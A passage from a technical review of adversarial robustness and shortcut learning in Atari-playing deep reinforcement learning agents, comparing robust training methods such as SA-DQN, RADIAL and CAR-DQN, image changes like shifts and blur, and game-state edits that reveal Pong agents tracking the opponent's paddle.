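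If the optimal policy is robust, ordinary DQNs must be vulnerable because they fall short of it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which measures average error. Suppose the states of a game form a line of length 1, and a perturbation can move the observed state by 0.01. A network has the right values everywhere except in 50 evenly spaced slivers, each 0.00001 wide, where it is wrong by 1. The average error is only 0.0005, and the agent rarely enters a sliver in normal play. But every state is within 0.01 of a sliver, so an adversary can always move the observation into one. A low enough worst-case error prevents this, because the best action keeps the highest value if every error is less than half the gap between the two best actions' values.

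The theorem shows that action values with a low average error can be vulnerable almost everywhere, but not that DQN training produces such values. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, a 2025 follow-up, extends the argument to policy-based methods.

Minimising the true worst-case error isn't practical, so their method, CAR-DQN, minimises

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)} \big|\,y_i - Q(\hat s, a_i)\,\big|,$$

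where $y_i$ is the usual target for a stored step and the weight $\alpha_i$ is larger for steps with larger errors. SA-DQN asks only that the greedy action stay on top, but CAR-DQN asks for the correct value of the action taken, in every permitted version of the frame.

Unlike an ordinary loss, this one is computed on the worst perturbation of each frame and gives more weight to the worst frames. Li and colleagues tested the second part by varying the weights. In Road Runner, the score under attack was 48,230 with their usual weights, 36,760 with equal weights, and 0 with an ordinary average loss. In the other three games, equal weights made little difference. Most of the robustness therefore comes from training on the worst perturbation near each frame rather than from giving the worst frames more weight.

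### The cost in score

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, the most recent comparison, studies simulated robots rather than DQNs. It reports that training against the strongest adversary lowered the unperturbed score by 32% to 72% across four robots, but also made the agents much harder to attack. For the four-legged Ant, the score under the worst attack rose from −3,107 to 1,648.

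The paper attributes the lost score to optimisation. The same policy is best with and without the adversary, but the strongest adversary creates many points where learning stalls. Adjusting the adversary's strength during training improved scores both with and without the adversary. How much score is lost also depends heavily on the method. When Oikarinen and colleagues applied RADIAL to three of these robots, the unperturbed score rose from 3,635 to 5,252 for Walker2D and from 2,741 to 3,738 for Hopper, but fell from 5,566 to 4,724 for Half Cheetah. If robust training had to discard patterns essential to a task, every method should lower the unperturbed score on that task.

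The table gives each DQN's score without an attack and its score under a ten-step gradient attack that changes each pixel by up to 1/255. The figure in brackets is the share of actions guaranteed by bounds to stay the same under any perturbation of that size. The RADIAL figures come from tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, and the rest from tests by Li and colleagues.

| No attack / under attack (guaranteed actions) | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
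|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 (0%) | 33.9 / 0.0 (0%) | 1,317 / 22 (0%) | 41,492 / 0 (0%) |
| SA-DQN, gradient search | 21.0 / 21.0 (0%) | 33.6 / 23.4 (25%) | 1,249 / 966 (0%) | 33,380 / 20,482 (0%) |
| SA-DQN, bounds | 21.0 / 21.0 (100%) | 30.0 / 30.0 (100%) | 1,236 / 1,232 (99%) | 46,372 / 44,960 (82%) |
| RADIAL | 21.0 / 21.0 (89%) | 33.2 / 33.4 (99.8%) | 1,350 / 1,350 (98%) | 44,495 / 44,445 (99%) |
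| CAR-DQN, bounds | 21.0 / 21.0 (98.5%) | 33.3 / 33.2 (98%) | 1,356 / 1,357 (97%) | 49,500 / 48,230 (95%) |

SA-DQN with bounds loses about 12% of the score in Freeway and 6% in Bank Heist. RADIAL and CAR-DQN lose at most 2% in any game and gain a little in two. The gains may come only from extra training, since Li and colleagues trained the robust networks for 4.5 million steps starting from an ordinary network that had already trained for six million.

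These networks were trained against perturbations of 1/255, and their resistance to larger ones varies. At 5/255, RADIAL still scored a perfect 21 in Pong, while SA-DQN scored −19.75. In Road Runner, RADIAL's score fell to 23,820 and SA-DQN's to 3,350.

### What the bounds guarantee

An agent that scores well under one attack may still do badly under a stronger one. In the robot experiments, an attack that uses the agent's gradients lowered an ordinary Hopper agent's score from 3,081 to 1,763, while an adversary trained by reinforcement learning lowered it to 79. Bounds on the action values cover all permitted perturbations at once. If they show that the agent's action can't change at any step of an episode, the first action stays the same, so the second frame is the same as it would be without an attack, and so on to the end. SA-DQN achieves this in Pong and Freeway.

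A guarantee rate below 100% is much weaker. At fifteen decisions a second, a rate of 98.5% leaves an unguaranteed decision about every four seconds, and a single changed action can lead to frames that the test never covered. But an action without a guarantee isn't necessarily vulnerable. CAR-DQN trained by gradient search scored 33.7 in Freeway under attack, compared with 34.0 without it, although the bounds guaranteed none of its actions.

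Oikarinen and colleagues estimate the worst possible score by having the agent take, at each step, the lowest-valued action the bounds can't exclude. For SA-DQN in Road Runner, this greedy worst-case reward was 0, although the agent scored 44,300 under the gradient attack. The true worst case could lie anywhere between the two, because the bounds may allow actions that no perturbation can cause. In a short Freeway test, the estimate usually matched the result of an exhaustive search through the actions the bounds allowed.

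Other methods guarantee the expected score directly. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, study agents that add random noise to their own observations, which makes a perturbed observation harder to tell from a true one. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the perturbations over the whole episode have a combined l2 norm of at most $\epsilon$, the simplest form of the argument limits the fall in expected score to a fraction

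$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

of the possible range, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\epsilon$ equals $\sigma$, this is 38%. They test a refined version in Lunar Lander and CartPole, two small control tasks. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed scores, but too much caution lowered them again.

Such guarantees are hard to extend to pixels. Changing each of the 28,224 inputs in one observation by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.66. To keep the fraction at 38% when even one observation is perturbed this way, the agent would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 0.66 to pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would obscure the image.

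### What the scores imply

The Atari scores are good evidence that a DQN can play well without being sensitive to perturbations, but they don't rule out that ordinary DQNs use faint patterns that predict reward. The ball, cars and roads in Atari frames are plainly visible. A network that can no longer use a faint pattern can get the same information from these objects, so removing the pattern may not lower the score. Pong is especially uninformative because its highest possible score is 21, so a small loss of skill might not show.

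The approximation-error explanation fits the scores well, since CAR-DQN corrects the action values near each frame and removes most of the sensitivity with little drop in score. SA-DQN's larger drop in score isn't evidence against this explanation, because a penalty that requires too large an action gap can lower the score by itself.

An ordinary A3C agent provides some further evidence that the images alone can't explain the DQN's extreme sensitivity. Without any robust training, Oikarinen and colleagues' agent kept its perfect score in Pong under the 1/255 attack and scored 31,040 in Road Runner, down from 34,420 without the attack. A DQN facing the same attack scored −21 in Pong and 0 in Road Runner. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the A3C agent was more resistant because of its max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch, and its more random training.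 However, its greedy worst-case reward in Pong was also −21, so a stronger attack might have succeeded.

Another of their experiments is consistent with the idea that some patterns help mainly in training. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of CoinRun and tested them on those levels and on new ones. On the training levels, the ordinary agent scored 8.31 and the RADIAL agent 7.12. On new levels, they scored 6.65 and 6.66, so the ordinary agent had an advantage only on levels it had already seen. Robust training may have stopped the RADIAL agent from using faint patterns specific to those levels, or it may have made the levels harder to memorise in other ways. Testing agents on the same Atari game they trained on would not reveal such a difference.

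The Atari comparisons don't vary network size, so they don't test the superposition explanation, which predicts that training against perturbations harms smaller networks more. They also don't test whether the networks rely on large shortcuts such as the opponent's paddle.

### Robust choices with inaccurate values

*Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* (Korkmaz, 2021) compares the action values of ordinary and robustly trained networks and finds that the ordinary networks estimate the values of non-optimal actions more accurately. A network's greedy action can therefore be robust to perturbations without its action values being accurate.

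The SA-DQN penalty could explain how this happens. In the example with values of 0.757 for up and 0.657 for the other two actions, the penalty pushed the two lower values down until they tied. The agent mostly takes greedy actions, so its memory contains relatively few steps that would correct the values of other actions. These errors also do little harm to training, because the target uses the value of the best next action. The agent can therefore play perfectly even when its values for the other actions are wrong or in the wrong order.

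RADIAL and CAR-DQN should distort the values differently. RADIAL puts little pressure on actions that are worth nearly the same. CAR-DQN trains the value of the action taken towards the usual target, but it learns little about actions that the agent rarely takes. To measure the errors in the values, an experimenter could save the game at many points, force each action once from each one, let the agent play on, and compare the discounted rewards with the network's outputs.

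Inaccurate values can also make a network look more robust than it is. If robust training has distorted the lowest values, Lin and colleagues' timed attack may strike at the wrong time or force a fairly harmless action. The greedy worst-case reward has the same weakness, because it uses the network's values to identify the worst action. Bounds that guarantee the greedy action are unaffected, since they don't depend on how the network ranks the other actions.

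### Perturbations that still work

Robustly trained networks are still vulnerable to some perturbations. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* reports that the Carlini–Wagner search found perturbations below 1/255 per pixel that changed the greedy action of SA-DQN agents in Road Runner, Bank Heist and Freeway. In Road Runner and Bank Heist, this is consistent with the guarantees, which don't cover every action. In Freeway, it conflicts with the guarantees for 100% of actions when SA-DQN is trained with bounds, because no search can change an action that is correctly guaranteed. The networks may have differed, since SA-DQN trained by gradient search had guarantees for only 25% of its Freeway actions.

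Korkmaz also took the smallest perturbations that changed each network's action and split them into waves of different frequencies. High frequencies are fine, pixel-by-pixel texture, and low frequencies are broad patches of light and dark. The perturbations for robust networks contained more low frequencies than those for ordinary networks. This fits the finding that sensitive directions move to different parts of the screen after robust training. However, directions computed on ordinary networks can still lower a robust network's score.

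A shift to lower frequencies describes the shape of the smallest successful perturbation, not its size, so it doesn't by itself make a network more vulnerable. It does suggest looking for failures at low frequencies. The lowest possible frequency is a uniform change to every pixel, which makes the whole screen lighter or darker, and the guarantees cover such a change only up to one grey level. Korkmaz also concludes that robust training with guarantees limits how well agents generalise.

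## Image changes that leave the game unchanged

Robust training protects a DQN against changes of about one grey level per pixel. Making a Pong frame 40 grey levels lighter, or moving the whole picture one pixel to the right, changes the input far more. But the ball is still the same distance from the paddle, and the same buttons still win the point. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, define a harmless change $f$ as one that preserves the action values:

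$$Q(s,a) = Q(f(s),a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

A network whose outputs depended only on causal variables would pass this test, provided it could still extract those variables from the altered image. Large changes may alter the task. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent rewarded for moving right, where rotating the image may change which action earns the reward. A rotation of one or two degrees doesn't have this problem.

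### Six changes that ignore the network

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) applied six simple changes to the frames given to Double DQNs playing five Atari games. None of the changes uses the network's gradients or Q-values.

The brightness and contrast change multiplies each pixel's grey level by $\alpha$ and adds $\beta$. Median blur replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a square around it. The perspective change tilts the picture slightly, and its size is the largest distance any corner moves. Compression discards fine detail, as JPEG encoding does. The other two changes are a rotation about the centre and a shift by whole pixels. The table gives the size of each change and the average score over ten runs, with a Carlini–Wagner perturbation for comparison.

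| Size of change: score (Korkmaz) | Bank Heist | James Bond | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner perturbation | 15 | 285 | −20.8 |
| Brightness and contrast ($\alpha$, $\beta$) | 1.2, 40: 17 | 0.9, 20: 45 | 1.7, 40: −21.0 |
| Median blur | 5 × 5: 18 | 3 × 3: 190 | 3 × 3: −21.0 |
| Rotation | 1.4°: 2 | 1.6°: 190 | 3°: −20.6 |
| Shift (across, down) | 1, 1: 13 | 0, 1: 70 | 2, 1: −21.0 |
| Perspective | 1: 1 | 1: 75 | 3: −20.9 |
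| Compression | 17 | 60 | −19.4 |

Most of the reported impacts imply unperturbed scores of roughly 850 in Bank Heist and 520 in James Bond. A rotation of 1.4 degrees therefore removes nearly all of the Bank Heist score, and a one-pixel shift removes most of the James Bond score. In James Bond, all six changes lowered the score more than the perturbation computed from the network did. The impacts were between 0.80 and 0.97 in River Raid and about 0.6 in Time Pilot.

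Korkmaz concludes that sensitive directions are abundant and that an adversary can find them without access to the network. However, the sizes of the image changes differ from game to game, which suggests that someone tried several sizes and checked how each affected the score.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with random noise of the same l2 norm, and these changes are not small by that measure. If Pong's paddle is two pixels wide, eight pixels tall and 0.5 brighter than the background, shifting it two pixels sideways changes 32 pixels by 0.5 in each of the four stacked frames, which gives an l2 norm of 5.7. Noise with this norm would change each input by about 0.034, or nearly nine grey levels. That is slightly stronger than the noise that ruined Kos and Song's A3C agent, so the shift may be harmful partly because it is large.

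### Ordinary and robust networks compared

Korkmaz then applied the same changes, at the same sizes, to networks trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL in Bank Heist and Pong. Rotation, shift, perspective and compression each had an impact of at least 0.96 on every network. We can't judge from these scores which agent is more robust, because all of them collapsed.

Smaller changes give a better comparison. When $\beta$ varied between 3.1 and 20, the robustly trained network's performance collapsed, while the ordinary network's barely dropped. Even the smallest of these changes is three times the limit used in robust training, so the result doesn't contradict the guarantees. But it shows that robust training can make a network worse at handling a change that an ordinary network tolerates. Korkmaz found the same pattern for other changes, including rotation and compression, over a wide range of sizes.

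The imaginary linear network from earlier suggests how this could happen. Adding 3.1 grey levels to every pixel moves its action gap by about 0.02 if the weights have random signs, but by 3.4 if they all have the same sign. An ordinary network could be very sensitive to fine patterns and still barely respond to a uniform change. Robust training may make a network less sensitive to fine patterns but leave it sensitive to broader ones, which would fit Korkmaz's earlier finding that the smallest successful perturbations of robust networks contain more low frequencies.

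With blur, by contrast, the impact in Bank Heist was 0.983 on the ordinary network and 0.985 on RADIAL, but only 0.003 on SA-DQN. In Pong the impacts for the same three networks were 1.0, 0.901 and 0.805. The last of these corresponds to a score of about −13, so the SA-DQN agent still won some points. The claim that robustly trained networks are less robust than ordinary ones is therefore too broad.

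### The frequency explanation

Korkmaz explains the failures of robust training by splitting each altered frame $\hat s$ into waves. For a frame of $I$ by $J$ pixels, the strength of the wave with frequencies $u$ and $v$, and the total energy at frequency $f$, are

$$\mathcal{F}(u,v)=\frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{p,q}\hat s(p,q)\,e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}\,(up/I+vq/J)},\qquad \mathcal{E}(f)=\sum_{\max(u,v)=f}|\mathcal{F}(u,v)|^2.$$

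In River Raid, the Carlini–Wagner perturbation added high-frequency energy and compression removed it. The brightness and perspective changes reduced low-frequency energy. On this account, robust training concentrates on high-frequency corruption and leaves the network more vulnerable in other parts of the spectrum.

This fits the brightness results but can't explain the shifts. If the picture wraps round at its edges, shifting it moves each wave's peaks but doesn't change the wave's strength. $\mathcal{E}(f)$ is therefore the same before and after a shift that makes the Pong agent lose every point. The energy of the difference between the two frames would be more informative. When an 84-pixel-wide frame shifts sideways by one pixel, a wave with $u$ cycles across the frame contributes its original energy multiplied by $4\sin^2(\pi u/84)$, which is about 0.006 for the broadest wave and 4 for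 the finest. A shift is in this sense mostly a high-frequency change, and robust training still didn't protect against it.

The drop at low frequencies also depends on the settings. In River Raid, the change multiplies each pixel by 2.4 and subtracts 275, which darkens the picture and so lowers $\mathcal{F}(0,0)$, the average grey level. The settings for Pong lighten the picture and would raise $\mathcal{F}(0,0)$.

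The training itself covers uniform changes of up to one grey level as well as fine patterns. A direct test of the explanation would compare how ordinary and robust networks respond to perturbations of equal l2 norm in different frequency bands.

### Changes that remove the ball

Some of these changes may remove information that any player needs. A 3 × 3 median blur replaces each pixel with the median of the nine pixels centered on it, so a bright object remains at a given point only if it covers at least five of the nine. The blur erases a 2 × 2 ball, which covers at most four. A paddle two pixels wide remains along most of its length because it covers six.

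If the blur is applied to the 84 by 84 frames, it could remove the ball from Pong but leave the paddles. The ball's position is a causal variable, so even an agent that relied entirely on it would fail. Downsampling can also remove objects. In the maze game in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reducing the image from 512 to 64 pixels a side made one of the two goal objects invisible about half the time.

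In Bank Heist, the 5 × 5 blur removes anything one or two pixels wide, since such an object covers at most ten of the 25 pixels and would have to cover thirteen to survive. The SA-DQN agent still kept almost its whole score, so the blurred frames must have contained enough information to play nearly as well as before. The ordinary DQN lost nearly everything on the same frames, and the erasure of necessary information is a poor explanation for that loss. This is the best evidence in the experiment that an ordinary DQN's action values can depend on fine detail that good play doesn't require. It doesn't show whether that detail predicted reward in training or whether the network just responded badly to its absence.

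The brightness settings can also remove information. If the program limits the result to the usual range of 0 to 255, the River Raid setting turns every pixel below 115 black, and the Pong setting turns every pixel of 127 or more white. Without that limit, the network receives values outside the range of any training frame.

Korkmaz uses a distance called LPIPS to argue that the changes are imperceptible. LPIPS compares how an image-recognition network's inner layers respond to two pictures. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced the measure and based it on people's judgments of distorted 64-by-64-pixel colour patches from two collections of photographs. Atari frames, by contrast, have flat backgrounds and tiny objects that decide the game.

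The Pong distances suggest that LPIPS doesn't suit such frames. The blurred frame is 0.035 from the original and the Carlini–Wagner frame is 0.613, about seventeen times further away. LPIPS averages differences over the whole picture, so losing a four-pixel ball barely changes the distance, while faint noise across a flat background may increase it a lot. A person trying to play the game would probably notice the missing ball first. Even by this measure, the simple changes aren't always smaller. In Bank Heist, blur has a distance of 0.167, compared with 0.066 for Carlini–Wagner.

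### Why one pixel matters

Shifting the picture leaves the ball and nearly everything else visible, so erasure can't explain the Pong score of −21. But a network trained only on unshifted frames hasn't been trained to ignore shifts. Pong's paddle moves up and down in a fixed column, and a two-pixel sideways shift puts it in a column where it never appeared during training. Training therefore never corrected the network's response to a paddle there.

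Convolutional layers don't solve this problem, even though they use the same filters everywhere. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) explains why. Most such networks skip positions to save computation, and the usual DQN moves its first filters four pixels at a time. For example, suppose a filter subtracts the second pixel in each pair from the first and moves two pixels at a time. On the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 it outputs 0, 0, 0 and misses the object. If the object moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the output becomes 0, −1, 1. Even if the filter outputs shifted perfectly with the object, the Q-values could change, because the fully connected layer that follows has separate weights for each position.

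In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) reduced this dependence on position by averaging each filter's output over the whole picture before the fully connected layers. With PPO agents, their largest network had 35% fewer weights than the version without averaging and scored 17% higher on unseen levels of sixteen games. The gains were largest in games where the picture isn't centred on the player's character.

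Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018), in *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*, show how a Q-learner can come to rely on screen position. In their game, a grey block has to jump over a white one from exactly the right distance. They trained a Double DQN on six combinations of floor height and obstacle position. The agent could learn the distance at which to jump, or it could memorise where on the screen to jump for each combination. Both methods solve all six training tasks, but only the first works on new ones.

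The trained agent solved 36 of 1,265 new combinations. Tachet des Combes and colleagues then placed the game at a random position on a larger black screen in each training episode, which made the memorised positions unreliable. The best agent trained this way solved 1,263 of the combinations. It could also jump over two obstacles in a row, which it had never seen in training. Replacing the fully connected layers with pooling hadn't helped, so a less position-dependent design isn't always enough.

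Screen position was therefore a shortcut in this game. Something similar could happen in Pong, although Pong's ball and paddles appear in many more combinations. Moving a block by one pixel changes the pixels at its edges by their full contrast, so this kind of shortcut isn't a faint pattern.

### Q-learning on shifted images

Random shifts are now a common part of Q-learning from images, mainly because they speed up learning. The method of Kostrikov and colleagues, called DrQ, adds four pixels to each side of a stored frame by repeating the edge, then cuts out a random 84 by 84 window. This shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. DrQ can also average the target over $K$ shifted copies of the next frame:

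$$y = r + \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{a'} Q\big(f_k(s'),a';\theta^-\big).$$

They tested a simpler version with $K=1$ on 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 training steps. The base agent was a Double DQN with some later improvements, and the new version also slightly varied the frames' brightness. Scores rose in 24 of the games, for example from −19.4 to −8.5 in Pong and from 74 to 169 in Bank Heist. The median score, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, rose from 0.058 to 0.268.

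These tests used unshifted frames, so they don't measure resistance to shifts. Other experiments suggest that the benefit of training with shifts doesn't come from that resistance. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated running robot with random shifts, using the later version of DrQ from *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021). When they switched the shifts off after 500,000 steps, performance improved slightly. A robot trained without shifts from the start made no consistent progress.

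They then trained on 15,000 stored steps of random behaviour. The network trained without shifts fit its training targets more closely, with a loss of 0.0021 compared with 0.021, but its agent scored only 9.2, compared with 86.5 with shifts. That network's values correlated almost perfectly with the target network's values and much less with the rewards that followed. Its image features were 2.85 times more sensitive to small changes in the input.

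This supports the approximation-error explanation, because the network became more sensitive while fitting the errors in its own targets. The evidence is indirect for Atari DQNs, since the experiment covers the early training of a robot that uses a separate network to choose actions. Cetin and colleagues also smoothed the gradients inside the network directly, without shifting any images, and outperformed earlier methods on both the robot tasks and the 100,000-step Atari test.

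Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the benefit to a different part of the network, the layers that estimate values. They think random shifts keep these layers able to learn from new data. They found that the shifts still helped when the image-processing layers came from a network trained on photographs and stayed fixed. Both explanations could be partly right, and neither requires the agent to benefit from ignoring shifts.

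Training on small shifts doesn't guarantee resistance to large ones. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, tested DrQ agents on larger shifts and on rotations. In a walking task, the average score under the hardest shifts rose from 36 to 641 when they trained the agents on shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 180 degrees, and changes of colour and background. Over all the shifted and rotated tests, the average rose from 184 to 690.

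The training method mattered as much as the images. Altering every input, including the frames used to compute the targets, gave an average of only 217. The successful method computes the targets from unaltered frames and trains the network to give the same values for altered ones. *MDP Playground* (2019) also found shifts hard to learn from. Shifts gave DQN the most trouble of the image changes it tested on simple tasks, and DQN performed better when fewer shifts were possible.

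A network can therefore learn to ignore the picture's position on the screen if its training makes that position uninformative. Testing a DQN trained with random shifts against Korkmaz's six changes and a faint gradient attack would help separate sensitivity to position from sensitivity to invisible perturbations. If the agent still played well on shifted images but failed under the faint attack, its dependence on screen position couldn't be the main cause of that failure.

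## Changes to the game itself

Shifting a whole Pong frame moves the ball and both paddles together, and a faint perturbation doesn't move them at all. An agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle could therefore respond identically to every image change described so far. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs frames in which the opponent's paddle is somewhere it would not normally be for that ball position. The most direct way to get such frames is to change the game's state and have the game render them.

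### Editing the console's memory

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so experimenters can't rewrite the rules directly. In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues instead change the emulated console's memory while the game runs. They build on earlier work that mapped which memory cells hold each object's position, colour and visibility. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a ten-lane road, cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to 0 turns the cars black.

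It isn't always obvious which memory cell to overwrite. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 does nothing because the game replaces the value at the next step. In a variant called Lazy Enemy, a program tracks the ball's direction by comparing its position at each step with its previous position. While the ball is travelling towards the agent, the program holds the opponent's paddle at the height where it hit the ball. The opponent moves normally once the agent returns the ball.

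The same kind of edit could measure directly what the Q-values depend on. An experimenter would save the game just before a decision, place the opponent's paddle at different heights $o$ without moving anything else, and compute

$$D(o) = Q(s_o,\text{up}) - Q(s_o,\text{down}).$$

If the sign of $D$ changes with $o$, moving the opponent's paddle alone can reverse the network's preference between up and down. The edit would have to cover all four stacked frames, or the paddle would appear to jump. Published experiments on DQNs mostly leave an edit in place for whole games and compare scores. The comparison shows whether a dependence matters for play, but a score can fall for several reasons.

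One reason is that an edit often changes more than the experimenter intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from the study of causal models. For example, removing an enemy from a game also removes any points the player could earn by shooting it.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong's built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996.

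A correlation this high makes the opponent's paddle nearly as useful as the ball. The court is about 156 pixels high at the game's full resolution. If the ball is equally likely to be at any height, its height has a standard deviation of 45 pixels, and predicting it from the opponent's paddle gives a typical error of

$$45 \times \sqrt{1-0.996^2} \approx 4 \text{ pixels}.$$

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it can be off by about 8 pixels and still meet the ball. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

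Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem using a kind of agent whose decisions people can read. The agent receives a list of objects and their positions, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In the Pong frame they examined, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

They then made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. Both the decision-tree agents and ordinary PPO agents that play from pixels fell to about the level of random play. DQNs showed similar drops. One DQN that easily beat the opponent in the original game couldn't return the ball when the opponent was hidden.

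These frames still show the ball and the agent's paddle, which is all the agent needs to meet the ball. But a frame with only one paddle is unlike anything in training, and an agent could fail for that reason. Lazy Enemy is a better test because both paddles are visible, each at a height it often occupies in ordinary play. Only the combination of the opponent's height and the ball's height is new.

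*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 in Lazy Enemy, a variant that isn't inherently harder than the original game. In the HackAtari paper, PPO agents trained on the original game scored −12.6 in Lazy Enemy, but agents trained on Lazy Enemy scored 18.1, so the pixels contain enough information to play it well.

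These failures are strong evidence that the agents use the opponent's paddle, but they don't show that the agents ignore the ball. Suppose an agent moves its paddle to a weighted average of the ball's height (80%) and the opponent's (20%). In training the two heights are nearly equal, so including the opponent's barely affects the agent's score. If the opponent freezes at a height of 100 pixels and the ball arrives at 160, the agent moves to 148 and is 12 pixels off, enough to miss. The DQN's score of −15 also means it won about six points to the opponent's 21, whereas random play wins almost none, so the ball probably still influenced its choices.

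Recording the agent's paddle position would help measure that influence. A DQN that follows the opponent should keep its paddle near the frozen paddle's height, while one that fails only because the combination of positions is new should miss less predictably.

### Testing claims from saliency maps

Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's outputs, did not reveal this problem. Delfosse and colleagues found that maps for PPO agents and DQNs playing Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a good player. An agent could produce such a map by watching the opponent's paddle to aim a shot past it, or by using the paddle to guess where the ball is.

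Atrey and colleagues had already tested claims based on such maps by changing the game state in ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can adjust every object. Their agents used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a close relative of A3C, so the results aren't direct evidence about DQNs.

In Breakout, a player who knocks a hole through the wall of bricks can send the ball behind it, where it bounces around and destroys many bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to aim for such a tunnel, and the maps seem to support this because they highlight the area around it. If agents' aiming for the tunnel were the reason for the highlighting, the maps should highlight the area around the tunnel wherever it is.

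Atrey and colleagues moved all the bricks sideways, which kept the tunnel but changed its position. The highlighting weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original highlighting pattern still didn't reappear. The highlighting therefore depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. This means the map doesn't support the claim that the agent aims at tunnels. The agent might still do so, because the experiment measured the highlighting and not where the agent sent the ball.

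Atrey and colleagues did measure behaviour in their experiment with Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers held the displayed score fixed, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to 0 now and then, or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier.

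The score digits don't control the enemies or the maze, so this is direct evidence that the agent's choices depended on something that doesn't cause reward. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent may have used the score to track its progress along a memorised route. Wang and colleagues' sensitivity maps had given only indirect evidence of a similar dependence in Enduro.

The maps couldn't show which of these changes were harmful. They highlighted the score about equally under all four, and the change in highlighting correlated only weakly with the change in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27). In another test, enemies closer to the player weren't highlighted more strongly, even though they had seemed to be when the researchers watched the game.

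### Simpler games, lower scores

Agents might fail on a changed game because the game is harder, so Blüml and colleagues concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. They tested six kinds of agent on 17 games, with one to four variants of each game. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and got no training on the variants.

Four of the six methods are value-based: DQN; C51, which estimates the whole distribution of future reward; M-DQN, which adds a term to the reward to stabilise training; and i-DQN, which learns a chain of value functions, each serving as the target for the next. The table gives their scores alongside those of human participants in the same study.

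| Original score / variant score (Blüml and colleagues) | DQN | C51 | i-DQN | M-DQN | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, Lazy Enemy | 19 / −15 | 5 / −13 | 19 / −18 | 20 / −16 | −15 / −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 / 0 | 32 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 34 / 0.4 | 18 / 36 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks still and aligned | 5,431 / 198 | 5,165 / 22 | 6,198 / 0 | 8,349 / 28 | 1,373 / 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 / 19 | 7,456 / 6 | 14,269 / 15 | 13,588 / 81 | 460 / 2,431 |
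| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 / 4 | 41 / 2 | 259 / 8 | 284 / 15 | 8 / 10 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 / 475 | not tested | 3,225 / 1,037 | 6,183 / 820 | 238 / 287 |
| Star Gunner, mountains removed | 59,269 / 50,838 | 31,894 / 24,688 | 55,411 / 9,726 | 63,181 / 58,931 | 2,436 / 2,937 |

Some variants also change how many points are available, so Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play, $R$, before comparing an agent's scores $M$:

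$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{variant}} - R_{\text{variant}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so the DQN's lead over random play falls from 39.6 points to 5.6, or by 86%. The DQN lost more than 80% of its lead in 13 of the 15 games that people also played. The exceptions were Star Gunner and Bowling, where it had scored worse than random play to begin with.

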